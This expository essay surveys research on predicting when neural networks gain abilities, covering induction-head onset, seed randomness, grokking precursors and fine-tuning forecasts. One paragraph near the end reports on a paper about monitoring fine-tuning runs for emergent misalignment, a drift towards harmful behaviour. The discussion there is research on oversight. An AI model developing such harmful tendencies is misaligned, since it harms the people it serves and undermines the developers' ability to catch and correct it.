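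Nayak and Varshney get a threshold by defining the ability differently. In their theory, a model can combine two skills if enough of its training text uses both. They also assume a model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. As shared text links more pairs of skills, a large connected group forms suddenly, as in the percolation model. In a random graph of 1,000 skills, this group begins to form at about 500 links, out of nearly 500,000 possible pairs. More advanced skills have prerequisites and need more shared text, so each level has its own threshold, with a plateau in performance before it.

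Whether combined skills appear gradually or suddenly depends on the assumption about A and C. Checking whether models succeed at combinations missing from their training text would test that assumption directly. Okawa's image models, whose scores were the products of the probabilities of separate skills, succeeded at some such combinations and failed at others.

### How far the derivations carry over to real text

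Cagnetta and colleagues made the most direct test on text that nobody had designed for the purpose. Their theory uses two measurable properties of a body of text, both concerning how far back useful information lies, and does not require a list of skills.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that the strongest correlation between tokens *n* places apart shrinks roughly as *n*^(−*β*). In a sample of *P* tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√*P*, and a model can detect the real correlation only if it is larger than this. The threshold for using context *n* tokens back is therefore an amount of training text proportional to *n*^(2*β*).

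The other property is how much context reduces uncertainty about the next token. When the model can see the previous *n* tokens, the uncertainty that even earlier tokens could remove falls as *n*^(−*γ*). Together, the two relations imply that the reducible loss should fall as *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

| Training text | *β* | *γ* | Predicted exponent | Extra data needed to double the usable context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
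| TinyStories (short stories written by AI models) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 3.4 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 3.7 times |

Transformers trained on each collection agreed with these predictions, within the uncertainty, over most of the range tested. This agreement is better evidence than a fitted curve because the theory has no constants to adjust. The value of *γ* was also nearly the same for several architectures, as it should be for an effective theory. However, there are far too many possible contexts to calculate *γ* by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from trained models. The tests reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context, whereas current models handle more than 100,000. The theory predicts an exponent for the average loss, not the onset of any particular ability.

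For one specific mechanism, researchers can predict the onset on ordinary web text. An induction head is an attention head that continues repetitions: if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, it raises the probability of B. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that such heads form after about

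*U* = e^13.26/(*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

updates of the weights, where *B* is the number of text passages in a batch and *C* is their length in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 passages it gives only 1,300 updates but 170 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.986, and the number of parameters made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion. Repeating six of the configurations with other seeds gave similar onsets.

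A developer can use this formula before training starts, but Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to completed runs instead of deriving it. The same is true of the boundary they found between data that produces induction heads and data that doesn't. They generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10 percent of positions were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 percent of the time. When it followed 10 percent of the time, they never formed, however common the recurrences were. Anyone can measure both quantities in a new body of text by counting.

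Researchers have found other thresholds by experiment in artificial reasoning tasks. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), models were poor at joining short chains of facts into a longer one unless the chains in the training data were at least 0.3 times as long as the full chain. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that the data needed to reason through *k* linked facts without writing out the steps grows exponentially with *k*, though a well-chosen order of training examples greatly reduces the amount. The survey adds that in large-scale training, models change from memorising to generalising at different times in different subject areas. A large model may therefore pass many thresholds without learning to reason at any single moment.

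### Whether real text contains a list of skills

To use the methods of Lubana or Nam on a real language model, a forecaster would need a list of the skills, how common each one is and which ones depend on others. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, and it is debatable whether one exists.

The best reason to doubt that thresholds can be calculated this way is that people can divide the same ability into skills in very different ways. Suppose that every skill takes 800 examples to learn, as in the parity networks. If three-digit addition is one skill, a model needs 800 sums. If each of the 810,000 possible sums is a separate fact to memorise, it needs 648 million. The text is the same in both cases, but the network learns from it differently. The unexplained exponents for unscrambling suggest that how a network will learn can be hard to predict even in a language whose rules are completely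 known. If the only way to discover the right division is to train the full network, then the threshold cannot be predicted in advance, even in principle.

However, the training text is finite and developers have all of it, so they can count its repetitions and correlations. The work on induction heads and context lengths shows that such counts are informative. Dependencies between skills can also be measured. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* describes a method that links skill A to skill B if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them. A forecaster needs to identify only the skills that matter for the ability in question, not every skill, and could look for them in small networks. This would work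 only if large networks divide the ability into the same skills. That is plausible for induction heads, since their onset doesn't depend on model size, but uncertain for arithmetic.

These arguments make the obstacle look mostly practical, since the forecaster has every fact except the effects of chance. But nobody has shown how to extract the list from the data, the architecture and the training rule with less computation than the training run itself. Counting is enough to tell whether a body of text is likely to produce induction heads, but no one has yet found what to count to predict addition.

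## Onset that differs by chance between training runs

Two training runs with the same data, architecture and settings can end with different abilities if their random seeds differ. This is easy to miss because most scaling studies train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models and found that for some abilities, the models fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it.

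The researchers worked mainly with small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position, and were tested on 40 digits. They trained 200 models at each size, each from a different random seed, and varied size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer. At many sizes, the accuracies formed a low cluster and a high cluster. The same happened with 250 seeds per size on a counting task, where models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60. Across model sizes, counting accuracy jumped suddenly in the runs with seed 93 but improved steadily in those with seed 205. A seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so following one seed amounts to picking one run at random from each size.

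### Smooth odds and sudden scores

Suppose that runs without an ability score 5 percent on a test, runs with it score 90 percent, and larger models succeed more often.

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average score rises by 17 points from each size to the next, but no single run scores close to the average at the middle sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single jump from 5 to 90 percent, which could come at any of the four steps. The developer also has a 41 percent chance of seeing a larger model score worse than a smaller one.

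The addition results were similar. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was a sharp change between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, the smallest size at which any run can learn it. When they varied the number of heads instead, the minimum was two per layer. Most runs succeeded only above these minimums. On the counting task, every single-layer model failed on long sequences, regardless of width, although nearly all its answers were right at the lengths it had trained on.

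Minimum capacity depends on what a network of a given size can represent and learn at all, while the size at which most runs succeed also depends on how often training finds the solution. In the made-up example, the smallest model already has the capacity, but a single training run has a 90 percent chance of failing. A developer would need 22 runs for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Many reported onsets come from one run per size, so they may be well above the minimum.

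Average accuracy can also mislead when the chance that a run succeeds changes. As the counting models became wider, their average accuracy fell and then recovered, but accuracy only rose among the runs that scored above 50 percent. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded. A forecaster who tracked the success rate separately from the accuracy of successful runs would have had a better chance of understanding the trend.

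An all-or-nothing score could split runs that differ only slightly into two clusters. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each correct answer and averaged these values over the test. This measure changes continuously as a model improves, yet the addition runs still formed two clusters.

### Clusters in language models

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam test. They did this 80 times for each mixture, except for some mixtures with the larger of their two models, where they did it 20 times.

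When MMLU made up 5 percent of the text, most models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they did not answer in the required multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, one group still scored near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, all the models scored around or above that level. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently at 10 percent. The models also formed two groups when measured by their loss on the answers. Their ordinary training loss, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds and did not reveal this difference.

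The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a pretrained model relearns an answer format. It is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, and randomising the top of a trained network differs from training one from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead writes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and other sentences in the data could encourage either one. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100 percent and some scored zero. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule varied by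 chance, so the result of a single run was harder to forecast than with the smaller models. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences favoured the right one.

### Finding an attention pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They studied Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One test gives the model a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points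 in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

In a typical run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so pass/fail scoring can't explain the jump. Onset also varied between strings within a single run, so even one run has no precise step at which the model learned to copy.

Baherwani and colleagues used a method called patching to test whether the model had lacked the right attention patterns. They ran the last checkpoint before the jump on the test string, but replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the next checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Some of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to the token that should be copied, and the task needed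 both. The model must therefore have had most of what else it needed for the task shortly before the jump. But patching requires the later checkpoint, so it can explain an onset only after it has happened.

They then trained transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, each output bit was the parity of a fixed set of input bits. With 8 input bits, the models could learn sets of any size. With 16, they had the most difficulty when each set contained about half the bits. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each set contained a single bit or all of them.

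In the other task, the models had to predict the next row of a cellular automaton. Longer rows make it harder to find the three cells that determine each new cell, without making the rule more complicated. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased every attention head towards the right cells, progress began after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

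Models with more heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern. If that chance were 5 percent, at least one head would learn the pattern in 34 percent of training runs for a model with 8 heads and 81 percent for a model with 32. This would explain why the odds rise smoothly with size even though each run either has the pattern or lacks it. The Pythia models are small and the tests simple, so the explanation may not extend to more complex abilities.

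Onset does not always vary this much. The induction heads that Aoyama and colleagues studied formed at similar training steps with different seeds, perhaps because repetition is so common in ordinary text that learning to use it depends less on chance.

### Whether the starting point reveals the outcome

Repeating a training run from the same micro facts gives the same outcome. By Bedau's criterion, that outcome is weakly emergent only if there is no quicker way to find it than repeating the run. The initial weights are the obvious place to look for a quicker way.

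*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports discouraging results. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. They then trained each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example for this task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test combined cities from both groups. The models' losses after the first stage were within 5 percent of one another, but their best accuracy on the test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 15 models reached 30 percent. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of these, about as many as a random selection would.

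Yang and Park also paired the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other initial weights. High scores therefore came from lucky combinations of the two, not from either alone. A forecaster would have to work out how the weights and the data interact, which is what training does.

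Having the trained weights helped only somewhat. Yang and Park's best test of models at the end of the first stage ranked 7 of the 15 good ones in the top tenth, along with about 20 others. The difference between good and poor models seems to come from the internal map of the cities that each model forms. Copying a good model's map into two poor models raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 percent, but no one knows which property of the map makes it good.

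Researchers have found shortcuts for forecasting simpler networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 23. Each neuron's random initial weights are a mixture of waves with 11 different frequencies, and by the end of training one frequency dominates. It is usually one whose wave starts out large and whose positions in the two layers are already close to the relation that training will produce. The initial weights can therefore be used to predict which frequency each neuron is likely to learn. The paper's proof assumes that these weights are small. The result also predicts how a network will do the task rather than whether it will learn to do it, and the networks in this experiment reliably learned the task whatever their seed.

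In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) predicted the onset times themselves for linear networks learning rules such as "one step of relation *z* has the same effect as a step of *x* and then a step of *y*". For a network with one layer, the error on each rule is a sum of terms that shrink exponentially at known rates, so a formula that takes the initial weights gives the error at any time. With two or three layers the terms interact, so Rydel had to compute them numerically. At every depth, at least 98.8 percent of the predicted onsets were off by no more than 25 passes through the data.

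These predictions are very accurate, but a numerical calculation that follows the weights through training is closer to a simulation than to a formula. Adding one layer was enough to cause this change, even without nonlinear steps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) also forecasts a run's onset from its early signs, though only once the run is under way.

### Chance from the hardware

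Even with the same seed, rounding differences in the hardware can change the outcome of a training run. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured this effect in image classifiers, training 100 networks for each source of chance while keeping the other sources constant.

| What varied between runs | Typical spread in accuracy (standard deviation) | Images on which two networks disagreed |
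|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Rounding in the processor's software library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

Rounding alone produced almost as much variation as completely different initial weights, and combining all the sources added very little. Summers and Dinneen also changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy was 41 percent and the original's was 31 percent, but both ended at about 90 percent. Final overall accuracy was therefore easy to forecast, although the answer for a particular image often was not.

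A disturbance matters most near the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other sources of chance and found that changing a single weight early on sent two otherwise identical runs towards different solutions, whereas the same change later had little effect. Unlike in the usual mathematical picture of chaos, the distance between the runs did not grow exponentially.

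Engineers can remove the variation caused by rounding and the arbitrary order of execution. Summers and Dinneen could switch it off in their software library, with a loss of about 15 percent in speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes training software that always adds numbers in the same order and loses very little speed. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, argue that rounding and execution order make language models indeterministic, and propose that this unrepeatability could be a basis for genuinely novel behaviour and even for autonomy. But it would be strange if a model's behaviour stopped being novel because its developers had installed software that makes its training repeatable.

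Deterministic settings make training repeatable only on the same type of graphics processor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types divide up the same calculation differently, which changes the rounding. As a result, two types can produce models with similar accuracy but very different individual predictions. A forecaster who wants only the odds of onset can probably ignore the hardware, since rounding adds little to the variation that seeds already cause.

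### Odds for a model that developers train once

A forecaster can estimate the odds that a training run will produce an ability without being able to predict the result of any one run, just as past records show how often it rains in a town at a given time of year but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. If 90 percent of runs succeed and a forecaster says "90 percent" every time, the average Brier score is 0.18. If half succeed, the best possible average is 0.5, which a forecaster could get by saying "50 percent" without knowing anything. The odds are therefore least useful around the model size at which an ability usually appears, which is where developers most want a forecast.

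Developers usually train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once, whereas climate scientists have decades of daily records. Zhao and colleagues could train hundreds of models because each took at most six hours on one processor. Even with ten runs per size, the estimated success rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points if the true rate is 50 percent. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), whose largest models were far smaller than frontier models, reports single runs for its main experiments because of the cost. A forecaster would have to estimate success rates in small models, then extrapolate both those rates and the score of a successful run to frontier size.

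Chance might matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike until about step 256, diverged until about step 2,000 as the models learned to use context, and then slowly became more alike again. The larger models converged faster in this phase, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had begun. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced these extra seeds, also found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

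Other results suggest that large models can still differ between seeds in particular abilities and habits. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, 3-billion-parameter models trained with three seeds had average test scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but the spread on a grammar test was 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences on several tests among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the data was the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that was trained further to reason in Greek. It always did so with all three seeds, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. A forecaster who had seen only one seed could have predicted that the others would reason in Greek, but not how often they would omit the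 final line.

A single frontier run also provides little evidence about whether a forecast was good. If a forecaster gives an ability a 70 percent chance and the model lacks it, the forecast may still have been right. Forecasting many abilities at once would help. If 100 abilities are each given a 70 percent chance and appear independently, the model should have about 61 to 79 of them. However, abilities that rely on the same attention pattern are likely to appear together or not at all, so 100 forecasts about one model may amount to far fewer independent tests.

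## Signs that come before an ability

Nobody can yet tell from a transformer's initial weights when a training run will produce a given ability, but signs may appear during the run. A forecaster then has to carry out part of the training to forecast the rest. The most useful sign is a precursor, a measurable internal change that comes before the ability and is part of how it arises.

### Induction heads and the head they depend on

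After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The position of "sat" therefore holds a record of "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head finds the position with the matching record and copies "sat". Without these records, it could find the first "cat" but not the word that followed.

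An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a transformer with only one layer should never form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found them in every model they studied with more than one layer, but in no one-layer model. They then changed the attention heads so that each could combine information about a token with information about the token before it, which removed the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text much better, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

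The change is abrupt. Olsson and colleagues compared each model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. At that level, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early on. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, one model got better at completing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

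Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this benefit. In large models, induction heads and the benefit appeared together, but this evidence is weaker because Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 checkpoints to compare, and other mechanisms may form at the same time.

If induction heads depend on a previous-token head, that head should form first. Howe checked this in three families of public models. In the table, the previous-token score is the share of attention that the strongest such head gives to the preceding token. The copying advantage is how much better, in nats, a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears in a text. Howe counted a model as having the ability once its copying advantage reached 2 nats.

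| Model family | Training text so far (tokens) | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | First checkpoint with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

The previous-token head came first in all three families, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how far in advance it appeared. The ability also doesn't always last. The smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads later in training.

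Some of the delay between an internal change and an ability can come from how the ability is scored. Aoyama and colleagues observed that the attention pattern of induction heads appears slightly before copying accuracy rises. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so it doesn't change when the right token moves from 50,257th place to second.

### Hidden progress in parity and grokking

A network can also improve steadily while its loss and accuracy barely change. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parity problems, in which only a few of the input bits matter. Most of the networks seemed to make no progress for a long time and then learned the task quickly.

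Barak and colleagues theorize that the relevant bits affect the weight updates slightly differently from the first step, and that training gradually amplifies this difference. Their results count against another explanation, that training searches at random until it finds the relevant bits. With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. If each training step tested one set at random, about a tenth of the runs would succeed within a tenth of the average time. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs.

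They could see this happening by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measurement showed gradual progress during the plateau and distinguished networks that were learning parity from networks trained on random answers. They used the term "progress measure" for a number computed from the weights that helps predict when training will succeed. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on the random choice of training examples, so for this task, one run helps predict when another run from the same initial weights will succeed.

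In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the mechanism behind a case of grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

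The finished network adds by rotating around a circle, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It represents the numbers *a* and *b* as waves, combines these into waves for *a* + *b*, and gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the wave's frequency. The cosine is largest when *c* is correct. Adding the scores for five frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

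Nanda and colleagues then examined earlier checkpoints. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to measure how much it relied on them, and separately kept only those frequencies to measure how well the mechanism worked alone. The network memorised the training pairs for the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually switched to the wave mechanism until about pass 9,400, although its ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the other pairs. Its loss on the other pairs fell suddenly only after that, as it discarded what it had memorised, so the mechanism was largely in place before the ability appeared.

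This explains the jump but doesn't forecast it, because Nanda and colleagues learned which five frequencies to track from the finished network. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. In He, Wang and colleagues' work on modular addition, the initial weights indicated which frequency each neuron would probably learn. This might help researchers choose the measure beforehand, but it doesn't show when the jump will come.

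Understanding a mechanism can still lead to new predictions. The survey describes a theory that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one. The theory predicted, and experiments confirmed, that networks could lose an ability they had grokked and that some would grok only partially.

### Forecasts for individual runs

Howe used the previous-token head to forecast the onset of copying in each run, with a margin of error. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed. They learned an artificial language in which each token affects the probabilities of the next. Passages in the language recur at varying distances so that models can't copy by position alone. Onset was the step at which the copying advantage reached 2 nats and stayed there for two checks in a row. It ranged from step 5,650 to 7,400.

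Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only the batch size and the passage length, so it gives the same onset for all 30 runs. The precursor, the previous-token score, did distinguish between them. Howe set an alarm to go off when this score reached 0.10, and the runs triggered it in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time from alarm to onset was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the training up to onset.

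An alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold optimised in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well. But its median lead time was only 50 steps, and at worst it went off 25 steps after onset. An alarm that always went off exactly at onset would have a perfect rank correlation but give no warning, so a forecast has to be judged on both rank correlation and lead time. The slight early improvements in copying did not help predict timing on their own, since their rank correlation with onset was −0.03.

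Howe used half the runs to set a margin of error and predicted that onset would come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for all 15 of the other runs. Using the precursor reduced the largest error to about 150 steps, compared with 875 for predicting step 6,525 every time. However, these runs didn't differ much to begin with.

Howe then made three blind tests, publishing the rule before training the new models.

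| What was new in the test | Forecast of onset | Runs within the forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| A wider network and less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| A different learning rate (the size of each weight update) | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step | 5 of 5 |

The third test used a different rule because the first rule had broken down. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and onset became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had almost the same effect. Howe had expected a single setting to control the gap, but none did. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a median of 84 percent of the way to onset, a ratio for which Howe has no explanation. Onset therefore came at about 1.19 times the alarm's step, so if the alarm goes off at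 step 10,000, the best estimate for onset is step 11,900.

The ratio held under more conditions than the fixed gap, but its forecasts are less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted range is almost 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed gap. Five successes out of five are also limited evidence, because a rule that was right only 55 percent of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty.

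### False alarms

A forecaster also needs to know how often a warning sign appears in runs where the ability never does. Suppose a developer watches for 100 abilities, ten of which will appear. If the sign appears before all ten, but also appears for a tenth of the other 90, it gives ten correct warnings and nine false ones.

To measure this, Howe trained models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. The alarm never went off. This surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. But in this language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token is useful only for induction.

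To test for false alarms, Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one. This makes a previous-token head useful whether or not the model ever learns induction. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the head formed anyway and set off a false alarm every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. The same precursor had produced no false alarms in another language.

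With a second condition added, the alarm went off only if the model also showed a slight improvement in copying at the same check. This version produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could learn induction, the order of the alarms matched the order of onset perfectly, and the median lead time was 1,900 steps. Neither condition was reliable alone, because the previous-token head can form for other reasons and the early improvement in copying sometimes triggered a false alarm too.

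Across all the languages, Howe had 33 runs in which induction could not develop, and the appropriate alarm did not go off in any of them. If the real false-alarm rate were 9 percent, this result would still occur about one time in twenty. Howe had also built the trap and so knew what it was, but a developer who watches a precursor in a large model may not know what else the precursor is useful for.

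Howe's forecasts of grokking, based on 466 runs, failed more often. One rule combined several internal signals and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs like those used to fit it, but it failed when Howe intervened in training to control the overall size of the weights. The intervention disturbed the same signals that had prevented false alarms, so a change in the training method could disable an alarm that had seemed reliable. A rule that included limits derived from the known mechanism still gave 12,400 steps of warning.

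Other attempts could not be fixed this way. Some networks formed most of the right internal structure but never gained the ability, and no rule could keep false alarms for them below 5 percent. Thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or images did not work for the other. Another measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a follow-up test showed that it was responding mainly to Howe's interventions rather than to the coming ability.

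An alarm can detect a problem well, with few false alarms, and still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) evaluates an alarm for a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that can develop during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The false-alarm rate was 2 percent, and all five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the danger threshold. But in the 24 runs with both an alarm and a crossing, the alarm came early in four, at the crossing in 16 and late in four, so the median warning was zero steps.

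### A simulation cut short

Howe's forecasts start by training the model until the alarm goes off, which is an exact simulation of that part of the run. They then generalise from earlier runs to estimate what happens next. That estimate is not a derivation by Bedau's standard, so the ability's onset can still be weakly emergent.

Once the R-pentomino has settled, its future is certain. In Howe's runs, however, induction need not follow the previous-token head, and it never did in the blocked runs of the trap language.

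The precursor also saves little computation, because the forecaster still has to simulate about 84 percent of the steps to onset. That is about 5,060 steps for an onset at step 6,000 and 506,000 for one at step 600,000. A formula like the one for rule 128 would save almost all of that work. The precursor mainly gives a developer watching a real run time to test the model or pause training before the ability appears.

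### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict the pretraining loss at which models begin to do better than chance on a task, using only models of different sizes that still scored at or near chance. They found that fine-tuning on examples of the task shifts this point to weaker models, and that more examples shift it further. A forecaster can therefore measure the point with several amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolate to where it would be without fine-tuning.

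They describe the score of a model with loss *L*, fine-tuned on *D* examples, as

score = *A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is how fast the score rises after onset, and *E*(*D*) is the loss at onset. The onset depends on the number of examples through

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

and the forecaster fits all the constants to the fine-tuned models. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning. Suppose, for instance, that *α* is 1 and that onset comes at a loss of 2.3 with 10,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 100. The forecast for a prompt with ten examples is 2.0.

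Snell and colleagues tried this on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They made the forecasts from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared them with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 nats of the true value.

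To test how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues left out the later checkpoints. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method could predict an ability's onset from models trained with about a quarter of the compute the ability required. On the other two tests, it needed models with about half. Forecasts from models with less compute failed. One GSM8K forecast also failed, even though another from a weaker model succeeded. They contrast these results with OpenAI's forecasts across a thousandfold range of compute, which were for abilities that smaller models already had.

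The method also correctly predicted which of two sets of training text would lead to an earlier onset on MMLU. A developer could use it to choose data without training a large model on each set.

Snell and colleagues made a more ambitious forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16 percent of problems. They predicted onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. There was no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against. The forecast also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be loose. The loss at the predicted onset was only about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's, yet reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would change the estimated size by a factor of nearly three.

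Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on newer models. Berti and colleagues list it alongside other approaches, such as using easier proxy tasks on which early scores correlate with later abilities. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues have since used hints given to small models to make an accurate forecast across a thousandfold range of compute, although on only one of Snell and colleagues' four tests.

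It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the onset. It might speed up the formation of a new mechanism or strengthen one the model already has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. If it does so here, fine-tuning can reveal that a precursor exists even when nobody has identified it.

### Abilities without a known precursor

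Howe's method requires a named ability, a known mechanism behind it, and runs in which the ability never appears. Induction is unusual in having all three. Snell and colleagues' method doesn't require a known mechanism, but it needs a test for the ability and hundreds of examples for fine-tuning.

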